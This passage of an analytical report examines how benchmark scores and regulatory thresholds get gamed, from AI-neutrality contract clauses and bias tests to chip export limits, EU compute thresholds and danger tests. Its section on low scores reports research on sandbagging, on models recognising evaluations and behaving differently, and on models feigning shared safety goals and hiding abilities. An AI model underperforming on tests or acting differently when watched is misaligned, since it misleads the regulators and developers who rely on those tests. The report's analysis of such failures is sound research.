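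The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the ban on partisan judgments is gone and the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually and objectively. The government keeps the right to run automated checks for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor's share of the removal costs cannot exceed 25% of the affected order.

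No public report describes an agency using any of these remedies over political bias. This is weak evidence about what agencies do in private, since a buyer can choose another vendor without announcing why.

### Agencies define neutrality differently

Two hypothetical models show how much the definition matters. Model A leans left on tax policy because of its training data, though its developer never intended this. Model B leans right because its developer told it to, in instructions every user can read.

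| Rule | Model A: unintended lean | Model B: deliberate, visible lean |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order and M-26-04 | Probably allowed, because the ban on partisan judgments covers only intentional ones | Probably allowed, because users can see the judgments |
| Department of Energy clause | Violation, because the model's default answers favour one side | Violation, for the same reason |
| Department of War memo | Unclear, because the memo objects to ideological "tuning" | Violation if the tuning makes answers less truthful |
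| Final GSA clause | Probably allowed if the contractor made reasonable efforts | Unclear |

No single score could measure compliance with all these rules. Testing a model's answers can reveal the kind of lean that the Department of Energy prohibits, but not what the developer intended, which is central to the executive order. One would have to choose which of these qualities a neutrality score was supposed to measure before asking whether it has lost accuracy.

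### How a paired-prompt test works

A paired-prompt test sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides and compares the answers. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one request is to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other is to argue that it weakens it. A model that writes three paragraphs for the first and a few bullet points for the second has treated the two sides unequally, even if every sentence is true.

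Anthropic published an automated version in November 2025 that uses thousands of prompts. Another AI model grades the answers on three measures: whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged (even-handedness), whether they acknowledge counterarguments (opposing perspectives), and whether the model declined to help (refusals). Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the main grader, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, its newest model at the time, scored 94% for even-handedness, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

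For each pair, the grader gives a probability that the answers are even-handed. In Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval*, any probability above 0.5 counts as a pass, and the score is the share of pairs that pass. The score therefore ignores how far each probability is from 0.5. Suppose the grader gives one model 0.55 on all 100 pairs, and gives another 0.95 on 90 pairs and 0.45 on ten. The first scores 100% and the second 90%, although the second has the higher average probability, 0.90 against 0.55.

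The percentage also does not show which side a model favours. If 20 of 100 pairs are lopsided, the score is 80% whether all 20 favour the left or 10 favour each side. Only the first case is the kind of systematic lean that the Department of Energy's clause prohibits, so a buyer would need to know the direction of each failure as well as the total.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) took a different approach a month earlier. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader looked for five faults in the responses: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and declining to answer without good reason. GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier OpenAI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least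 biased model yet* (2025). The model was close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones.

An average over such prompts depends on how many of them are charged. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's bias score is 0.05 on calm prompts and 0.20 on charged ones. Its average is 0.065 if a tenth of the prompts are charged and 0.125 if half are. The test's maker can therefore change the score a lot without being dishonest, as with the rebuilt ImageNet tests. A vendor's bias score on one company's test can't be compared with a rival's score on another company's test.

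### Scoring well by saying little

A model can treat both sides equally by helping neither. The next table shows four invented ways of answering the pair on the Affordable Care Act, and the results a grader might give if it followed the three measures literally.

| The model's two answers | Even-handed | Acknowledges the other side | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed argument for each side, as requested | Yes | No | No |
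| A detailed argument for one side and bullet points for the other | No | No | No |
| The same short summary of the debate both times | Yes | Yes | No |
| A polite refusal both times | Yes | No | Yes |

Someone preparing for a debate would want the answers in the first row, because only those answers do what both requests asked. But the short summary scores best. Counting refusals detects a model that declines, much as China's limit on needless refusals does, but not one that hedges.

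Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them only sounded helpful and neutral without engaging with the request. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on the choice of grader. These results show a weakness in the measure, but they are not evidence that Meta or anyone else trained a model to exploit it.

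The weakness would matter more if contracts depended on the score. Teaching a model to give bland summaries is probably easier than teaching it to argue well for views that are rare in its training data. Anthropic has also published its test, so any developer can train a model on the prompts.

### When symmetry and accuracy conflict

The Affordable Care Act suits a paired test because informed people disagree about it, partly over values. Some other political disputes are about facts. For example, a test might pair a request to explain why human activity is the main cause of recent global warming with a request to explain why it is not. An accurate model would answer the first request in full, but its answer to the second would be that the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. A grader looking for equal depth and engagement would fail that pair, even though the model followed the truth-seeking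 principle.

Suppose 20 of 100 pairs are like this. A model that is accurate on those 20 and even-handed on the other 80 scores 80%, while a model that argues both sides of everything equally well scores 100%. An agency that ranked models by this score would choose the second model, and a pass mark of 90% would exclude the first. This harm would occur even if vendors did nothing to prepare for the test, but a vendor that trained its model towards the score would be training it to give false balance.

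A neutrality test could leave out questions with a factual answer, but someone would have to decide which questions those are, and the parties often disagree about that. The privacy group EPIC (2026), commenting on the GSA clause with three other organisations, warned that undefined neutrality standards could make the models the government buys less accurate, reliable and safe.

### Who decides what counts as bias

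EPIC and its partners also worried that if the government alone writes the test and judges the result, it can press vendors to adapt their models to the aims of whichever administration is in office. Brookings contrasts President Biden's order on AI, which warned of systems that deepen discrimination, with President Trump's description of that focus on equity as "toxic" ideology. A vendor that had tuned its model to satisfy the Biden administration might fail a test written by the Trump administration.

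Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, quoted in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), agrees that the government should evaluate models for bias, but objects that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. The AI developer Anthropic has also acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

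Hickok (2026), by contrast, criticises M-26-04 as too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Self-testing lets vendors choose among results, much as developers could on Chatbot Arena. A vendor could run several bias tests, or one test with several graders, and submit the most flattering result, because the memo does not require vendors to use the same test or report every result. It helps that an agency can ask for the method as well as the score, but it would need staff able to judge the method.

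A reseller may be unable to test or change the model. An industry coalition told GSA that contractors who only operate someone else's model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). In his memo, Vought partly anticipates this by telling agencies to expect less information from vendors further removed from the developer.

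### Did vendors respond?

OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests within four months of the executive order. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The order may have influenced when the companies published and how they presented their work, but Anthropic's work began earlier. It has reported political bias assessments for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, five months before the order. OpenAI described its test as the result of months of work.

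The order is also unlikely to explain GPT-5's lower bias. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, only 15 days after Trump signed the order, so most of the training must already have been finished when he signed it. Developers also had commercial reasons to reduce bias, since a biased chatbot can put off many of its users. Developers may even have influenced the government. A month after Anthropic published a bias test that used prompt pairs on political topics, Vought's memo gave the same kind of test as an example, though this does not prove that he took the idea from Anthropic.

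Researchers could get better evidence by testing models from before and after the order on a new set of political prompts. If models sold to the government changed more than comparable models not sold to it, the order would be a plausible cause. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Vendors' best-documented response was to lobby. GSA received more than 75 comments on its June 2026 draft. Palantir asked it to withdraw the rule, and other companies objected that "unbiased AI principles" was vague. The agency then removed most of that language and credited the comments for its revisions. Lobbying presumably cost the companies less than changing their models to comply.

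### Whether buyers use benchmark scores at all

A score can reward vendors for raising it only if it influences purchases. Under the federal rules, agencies may ask for scores and in some cases must plan to use them. The Department of Energy, for example, tells its buyers to include minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance in solicitations. But an agency can request a score without reading it, or read it and still choose on price. None of these documents records a purchase in which a score changed the agency's choice.

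Audits add little information. GAO found that selected agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, so the agencies themselves may not know how well the scores predicted performance. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a reform proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the Pentagon's existing evaluations as vendor-led or ad hoc. If that is right, much of what military buyers know about a model comes from the company selling it.

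There is even less evidence on private buyers. Willison's comparison of Chatbot Arena with OpenRouter suggests that software developers do not simply buy the top-ranked model, but it covers one service at one moment. Companies put benchmark scores in launch announcements, which suggests they expect the scores to impress someone, but this could be investors, journalists or job applicants as easily as buyers. A survey asking buyers whether they looked at scores would help only a little, because people are poor judges of what influenced them. Tender records would be more useful if they contained each bidder's scores and price along with the final choice. With enough of these records, researchers could estimate how much an extra benchmark point is worth to a vendor, as economists did for on-base percentage.

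## Regulatory limits that reward a low score: chips, training compute and danger tests

A vendor seeking a government contract benefits from a high neutrality score, and Virginia's 98% rule also rewarded a high score. Some AI rules instead attach a ban, a licence or extra duties to a high figure, so a developer benefits from staying below that figure. US limits on chip exports work this way, as do the European Union's threshold for training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and tests of whether a model could help someone do serious harm.

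Regulators often want companies to stay below the limit. A company that sells China a weaker chip has obeyed the export rule and served the rule's purpose. The rule fails if the measured figure goes down while the capability that worries the regulator stays about the same. This is the adversarial mechanism, with companies pushing the figure down instead of up.

### Chips designed to fit the export limits

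In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow China's development of AI for military use. The limit covered only chips that crossed two lines at once, as the chip research firm SemiAnalysis explains. They had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing speed that regulators now call total processing performance:

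total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 chip performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its figure is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The transfer rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

A company had to lower only one of the two figures to escape the limit. Nvidia left the processors in its A100 and H100 chips as fast as before, slowed the chips' connections, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. SemiAnalysis judged their performance in actual AI applications nearly identical to that of the originals and reported that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* reports that Intel did something similar with its Gaudi 2, and that the 2022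 rule did restrict supercomputers and other large installations. The slower connections may therefore have mattered more in the largest training runs.

A year later the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the limits. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some unrestricted chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The agency dropped the transfer rate and added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. Officials wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, but a lower limit on processing alone would also have caught old data-centre chips and gaming chips.

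For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the 2023 rule created three levels.

| Processing performance and density | Export to China |
|---|---|
| Performance of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Full licence, which the agency usually refuses |
| Performance of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or 1,600 or more with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice and a faster review |
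| Anything lower | No licence under this rule |

The next table applies both rules to Nvidia's chips, using the company's specifications.

| Chip | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Processing performance | Density | Restricted by 2022 limits? | Restricted by 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
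| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 was Nvidia's next chip for China. Soon after the new rule came out, Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* listed the reported specifications of the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2. Each of the three was just below a different part of the limit.

| Chip | Figure that kept it unrestricted | Line | Distance below the line |
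|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Performance of 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Density of 3.13 | 3.2 | 2.2% |
| L2 | Performance of 1,544 | 1,600 | 3.5% |

This is the clearest record of companies redesigning products around an AI rule. The H800 had a lower transfer rate than the H100 but was about as good for most AI work, so a rate below 600 no longer meant that a chip was weak. That is a Goodhart effect, with evidence that companies changed their behaviour and that the measure became less accurate. The H20, by contrast, had only 15% of the H100's processing performance. It was much weaker for training, and to that extent the 2023 limit worked.

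But the H20 could read from its memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, faster than the H100. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model, but the 2023 rule did not measure it. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government required a licence for the H20 too, and for any chip that matched its memory or connection speed.

### Revising the limits

Each revision also gives buyers a reason to buy before it takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended giving no notice in 2022 by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The 2023 rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the restrictions already applied to its most powerful data-centre chips, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports.

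A product can also change after the regulator has measured it. One company commenting on the 2022 rule warned that a Chinese computer below the supercomputer threshold could later be "quietly upgraded" past it. Another pointed out that Chinese users could rent computing power in other countries instead of importing chips. The agency shared the concern about rentals, but in the 2023 rule it only asked for comments on how to regulate them.

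In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The rule that followed in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), set new limits of 21,000 for processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory speed. The agency reviews applications for chips below both limits case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them.

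This time the government seems to have set the limits to fit the products. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200 a processing performance of 15,832 and the MI325X one of 20,800, which is 1% below the new limit. By this measure, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20. The government raised the limit because it had become willing to allow sales of more powerful chips, so the change is not evidence that the measure had become less accurate.

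The rule also makes it harder to design another chip to fit its limits. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the agency published it, and the exporter must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must choose and test a sample from every shipment. Virginia's police, by contrast, had to take a vendor's word that the installed software was the version NIST had tested. The rule also caps shipments of each chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States, which limits the damage if the figures poorly reflect what a chip can do.

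### Europe's threshold for training compute

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a similar idea to models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. For most language models,

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

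where tokens are words or pieces of words. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it takes 1.02 × 10²⁵ and crosses it, though the two models would probably have almost the same abilities.

Compute has practical advantages over benchmark scores as a regulatory measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but can measure benchmark scores only afterwards. It needs no test questions that could leak, and a developer cannot change it by teaching the model how to take tests. Larger training runs have also generally produced more capable models. The Act's preamble treats compute as only one approximation of capability, and the European Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

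The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and the number of users. A developer above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

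A developer contesting the label would benefit from low benchmark scores, since they would suggest that the model is less capable than its compute implies. But customers and investors prefer high scores, and a company that advertised its model as the best at programming would find it hard to convince the Commission that the same model was weak. This conflict somewhat discourages developers from deliberately scoring low on general benchmarks. It discourages them much less on tests of specific dangers, such as knowledge of chemical weapons, because few customers choose a chatbot for those abilities.

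The Commission also faces the separate problem of how much weight to give any benchmark. Eriksson and colleagues at its Joint Research Centre, who do not speak for the Commission, have reviewed criticisms of benchmarks. The published version of their review covers about 110 studies and groups the criticisms into nine areas, from careless data collection to the difficulty of testing for dangers nobody has foreseen. In one of the studies, only four of 24 well-known language model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating the results. In another, the developers of only nine of 30 models had published information about overlap between their training data and the test questions.

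Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks cannot serve as the only or main assurance of a model's capability and safety. They selected studies that primarily criticise benchmarks, so their review is a good guide to what can go wrong but not to how often it does. Their conclusion supports using compute alongside benchmarks, but they also doubt compute thresholds, citing work showing that newer training methods can make a model more capable with the same compute or less.

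Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that just reached the threshold in 2024 could then have an equally capable successor in 2026 that used a quarter as much compute and fell below the fixed threshold. Developers can also give a finished model more computing time for each answer, which improves its results on hard problems without adding to its training compute. The Act does count compute used to improve a model before release, such as for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, so a developer can't avoid the threshold just by splitting training into stages.

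This drift would be a Goodhart effect only if the threshold led developers to choose methods that lower compute more than capability. Developers have good reasons to save compute whether or not Europe regulates it. There is no well-documented case of a developer stopping just short of 10²⁵ operations to avoid the label. The incentive may be weak for the largest companies, because limiting a model to 10²⁵ operations could lose them more business than the duties cost. A smaller developer near the threshold has more reason to stop below it.

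Researchers could look for bunching, an unusual number of models just below the threshold and few just above it. Tax economists use this method to find people who adjust their income to stay in a lower bracket. The H20, L20 and L2 chips are a small example of bunching, which is visible because chip specifications are public. Bunching is harder to detect in training compute, because many AI developers keep that figure secret and outside estimates are usually too rough to tell 9 × 10²⁴ operations from 1.1 × 10²⁵.

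### Who decides that a model is safe enough

Training compute is not a measure of any specific ability, so some companies and governments test models directly for dangerous ones, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a weapon. A low score on these tests is reassuring, and a high one can lead to stronger safeguards or a delay.

Companies first set these limits for themselves. Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company could release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "Medium" or lower. OpenAI defined the risk levels, ran the tests and decided whether to release the model.

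President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It told US agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities within 60 days and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models exceed the threshold. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

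| Rule | Who sets the line | Who measures | What a figure below the line permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip limits of 2023 | Bureau of Industry and Security | The chip's maker | Export without a licence under this rule |
| EU compute threshold | EU lawmakers, with changes by the Commission | The developer | Release without the systemic-risk duties, unless the Commission designates the model |
| OpenAI's first framework | OpenAI | OpenAI | Release |
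| US order of June 2026 | NSA director | Federal agencies | Release without the early access for the government |

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). After the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records, the government handed over 132 pages, but the AI commentator Gary Marcus found nearly everything of interest blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration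 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There are good reasons to keep test questions about hacking secret, but the threshold is secret too, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model scored below it because the model was harmless or because the threshold was too high. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money. The government would still make the final decision.

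The order gives developers only a weak reason to want a low score. At most, they face a voluntary request for early access, and some may welcome a label marking their model as unusually powerful. A rule that blocked release would give them a much stronger reason to want one.

### What a low score can mean

A model can score low on a danger test because it lacks the ability, because it refuses to use it, or because it does worse in the test than it could. Users cannot get an ability from a model that lacks it, but a refusal protects the public only as long as the model keeps refusing.

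DualChem, a chemistry test from October 2026, illustrates the difference. Scale AI built it with the US government's CAISI, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were typically right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use.

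Suppose a model could answer 67% of such questions correctly but refuses 40% of them at random, and the test counts refusals as wrong. It would score 0.6 × 67%, or about 40%, and look less knowledgeable than the average model. That score would mislead a regulator that wanted to know how much chemistry the model had learned, but it might be the more relevant figure for one that cared only about what ordinary users could get from the model.

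Scale kept the questions private, and its policy chief told FedScoop that models overfit to widely available tests. On a danger test, overfitting can make a model look more dangerous than it is if it has memorised the answers, or safer if its developer has trained it to refuse those particular questions. Scale sells evaluations, so it benefits commercially if governments want their own tests, but the results for GSM8k and SWE-bench support its claim about overfitting.

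Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to detect. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when told to, did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on harmless ones. The experimenters also trained models to hide particular abilities. These results show that sandbagging is possible, but they are not evidence that any developer has used it to pass a safety test.

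A low score is easier to fake than a high one. A student who knows the subject can fail an exam on purpose, but one who doesn't know it would need help or luck to pass. A high score on fresh questions is therefore strong evidence of ability, while a low score, which the rules in this section rely on, is weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

To illustrate the difference, suppose that 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. In the second column, a third of the dangerous models that the test would otherwise have flagged get low scores despite having the dangerous ability.

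| | All models perform fully | Some dangerous models underperform |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 82% | 75% |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 2.6% | 9.5% |

Underperformance makes a cleared model almost four times as likely to be dangerous, but it hardly changes the chance that a model flagged for a high score is dangerous. A regulator that looked only at flagged models would therefore notice little wrong with the test.

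### When models recognise the test

A low score can mislead even if nobody at the company wants it to. Gasser and colleagues write that there is now direct evidence that advanced models can recognize when they are being evaluated and work out the test's purpose. They compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that the company's cars could detect an emissions test and run differently until it ended. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to treat tests differently without being instructed to.

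Developers train models partly on artificial exercises and reward careful behaviour in them. A model may learn to be careful in situations that look like exercises without becoming equally careful elsewhere. Danger tests often look like exercises too, so the model may refuse more or try less hard in the test than it would for a real user. The score then reflects how the model behaves when tested, but the regulator needs to know how it will behave after release. A model could also help more readily in a test than in real use if it takes a dangerous request to be fictional.

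Gasser and colleagues go further and argue that models adapt directly to an evaluation while it is still under way. I think this overstates the problem. Running a test does not normally change a model. The results usually make future scores less accurate only after the developer uses them in later training or in choosing which version to release. But a model does not need to adapt during a test if earlier training taught it to behave differently when tested.

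In their review, Eriksson and colleagues cite two related studies from 2024. In one, models gave a false impression of sharing their developers' safety goals, and in the other, they hid their abilities and aims. They note that such behaviour may be intentional or unintentional. Either way, it makes a low score a less reliable sign that a model is safe.

These findings show that models can recognise tests, but not how many published danger scores are too low as a result. To find out, researchers would have to compare how models behave in tests and in ordinary use, and there is little data on ordinary use. A March 2026 NIST report, summarised by Gasser and colleagues, found that governments and companies put far more effort into testing before release than into monitoring afterwards.

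### Developers' own reasons to want an accurate test

Developers have reasons to want an accurate danger score, even if it is higher. If a dangerous model passes a test and someone uses it to cause a disaster, the developer may face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of its customers. Its staff also need accurate results to decide which safeguards to build.

OpenAI's work on SWE-bench is some evidence for this. The company removed faulty tasks partly because those tasks made its models look less risky than they were. But the higher scores that followed were also good advertising, so the company had little to lose by correcting this error.

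The reply is weaker when most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $100 million, and releasing the model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage. If the developer would bear a tenth of that damage, its expected loss from release is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, which is less than the cost of waiting. The expected loss to society as a whole is $500 million. A developer that cares only about its own losses would therefore prefer a test that clears the model, even though it stands to lose $5 billion if the test is wrong.

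Legal liability can narrow this gap by making the developer pay for more of the damage. It would give the developer a stronger reason to check, before trusting a low score, whether the model had detected the test, though it would not stop the model from doing so.

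## Ways to keep a score informative, and what they cost

Some remedies suit only one kind of score. Chatbot Arena adjusts its votes for the length and formatting of answers, China's test counts needless refusals as well as failures to refuse, and researchers can give every model the same training before a test. Other remedies apply to almost any benchmark. The people who run a test can keep its questions secret and replace them, limit how often developers may take it, or ban preparation that helps only with the test. Buyers can test products on their own work and keep checking after buying. There is little evidence on how well any of these remedies works when a lot of money depends on the score.

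### Secret questions

Keeping test questions secret guards against contamination and against vendors studying leaked answers, because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. Secret questions can also expose inflated scores. Many models scored lower on the private GSM1k problems than on the public problems GSM1k was modelled on. Nobody seems to have compared how developers behave under a secret test and a public one, so it is unclear whether secrecy changes how they train.

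Secrecy is also hard to maintain. A closed commercial model runs on its developer's servers, so anyone who tests it has to send the developer the questions. The developer could keep them and pay someone to work out the answers. NIST avoids this by running face recognition software on its own computers. A tester who cannot do that needs either a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions or new questions for every round. Even the grade-school arithmetic problems in GSM1k cost about $150 each. Questions that challenge the best models of 2026 probably cost far more, because experts have to write them.

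Keeping questions secret also prevents the public from finding mistakes in them. OpenAI had to read SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to estimate that 30% of them were broken. One compromise is to publish questions after retiring them, though this is too late for a vendor that has already lost a contract over a faulty question. Another is to show the current questions to an independent auditor, whom the vendors and the public then have to trust.

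### A model of what developers train for

Even a secret test leaves developers free to practise the type of task it contains. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), use game theory to ask how an evaluator could discourage this. Their model has two players. The evaluator chooses a test, and the developer then builds whatever AI model it expects to score best. The evaluator wants good performance on every task that matters to society:

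value to society = sum over all tasks of (importance of the task × performance on it)

But the evaluator knows only some of these tasks. The developer may know others, perhaps from its own private tests, and is unsure which tasks the evaluator knows.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on any others. Preventing contamination by using only new questions does not remove this incentive to specialise, because performance on a task here means skill at that kind of problem, not recall of memorised answers. Truong and colleagues prove that if some tasks are missing from the list, no fixed published test can guarantee the best result for society.

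One proposal is for the evaluator to keep its list of tasks secret and pick one at random after the developer has finished its model. A developer that wants the highest expected score will then prepare for everything it thinks the evaluator might test, including tasks that are not on the list.

Suppose coding, law, medicine and translation matter equally, but the evaluator can test only coding and law. A developer has 100 units of effort, and its score on each task is ten times the square root of the effort it puts into that task.

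| What the developer believes | Effort on coding and on law | Effort on medicine and on translation | Score on each tested task | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published list: coding and law | 50 each | 0 | 71 | 35 |
| Secret list: all four equally likely | 25 each | 25 each | 50 | 50 |
| Secret list: coding and law twice as likely as the others | 40 each | 10 each | 63 | 47 |
| Secret list, but the developer guesses it | 50 each | 0 | 71 | 35 |

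In the second row, the test score is 21 points lower than with a published list, although the model is better overall. In the last row, secrecy has no benefit. Whether the remedy works therefore depends on what developers believe, which Truong and colleagues acknowledge is not always measurable. Real developers can often guess much of what a test covers, because buyers want to know what a score measures and a coding benchmark has to contain coding.

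Developers also learn from each round. If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks per round out of *N* that exist, the paper's upper limit on the loss to society after *t* rounds is proportional to

*kt* / (*kt* + *N*)

With 400 tasks in existence, this fraction reaches one half after 100 rounds if each round reveals four tasks, but after 13 rounds if each reveals 32. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows this increase but makes each score less reliable, because the random error is about three times as large with four tasks as with 32.

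To keep a score informative, the evaluator has to keep finding tasks the test has missed, for example from users' complaints, and adding them. Truong and colleagues simulated this process with 400 tasks derived from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They first used the results of 48 AI systems to estimate eight underlying skills. The simulated evaluator began with 90 tasks that drew on only four of these skills. Over 200 rounds, the loss to society kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its list of tasks, but rose and then declined if it did. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and correcting the list slowly, which the paper describes as the usual practice for public benchmarks.

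The simulated developer behaves as the theory assumes, so the experiment does not show what companies would do. The model has only one developer, which tries to raise its average score. If several developers were competing for first place, one might prefer to specialise and hope for a lucky draw. A vendor could also fairly complain if it lost a contract because the month's only task happened to be its weakest. Evaluators may not be able to correct their tests fast enough. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a collection of benchmarks run from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year.

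### Fewer attempts, with every result disclosed

Limiting submissions reduces the regressional effect of picking the luckiest of many results, and slows developers who use each score to tune the next version. Critics of Chatbot Arena have suggested a limit of three variants. If all variants are equally good and receive 3,000 votes each, picking the highest-rated of 27 gains about 13 points by luck, while picking the highest-rated of three would gain about 5. Publishing all 27 ratings would let readers correct for this luck without limiting how many variants developers test.

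The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body that publishes tests of computer speed, also limits selective reporting. Its rules for SPEC CPU 2026 require testers to run each program three times and use the median, or twice and use the slower time. If a company claims a result publicly, any SPEC member can demand the full record, which the company must supply within ten working days and which becomes public. These rules do not stop a company from repeating the whole test in private until it gets a result it likes.

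Submission limits burden honest developers. A vendor that fixes a fault just after a NIST test may have to wait four months to prove it. Companies may also evade a limit by entering through a partner, so whoever runs the test has to know who built each entry. It is harder to stop developers from practicing on a similar test. ArenaHard's results closely follow Chatbot Arena's ranking, so a developer could privately try thousands of variants on ArenaHard and submit only the best to Chatbot Arena. Limits are therefore most useful for tests that are hard to imitate.

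### SPEC and the Intel compiler

SPEC also bans some forms of preparation. The committee's chair, Silber-Chaussumier (2026), writes in *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites* that procurement teams use SPEC's processor benchmarks to compare computers. SPEC supplies real programs as source code, and the tester uses a compiler to turn them into processor instructions. A better compiler makes the programs run faster, which helps customers if it also speeds up their own software. But a compiler tuned to SPEC's programs may speed up other software very little.

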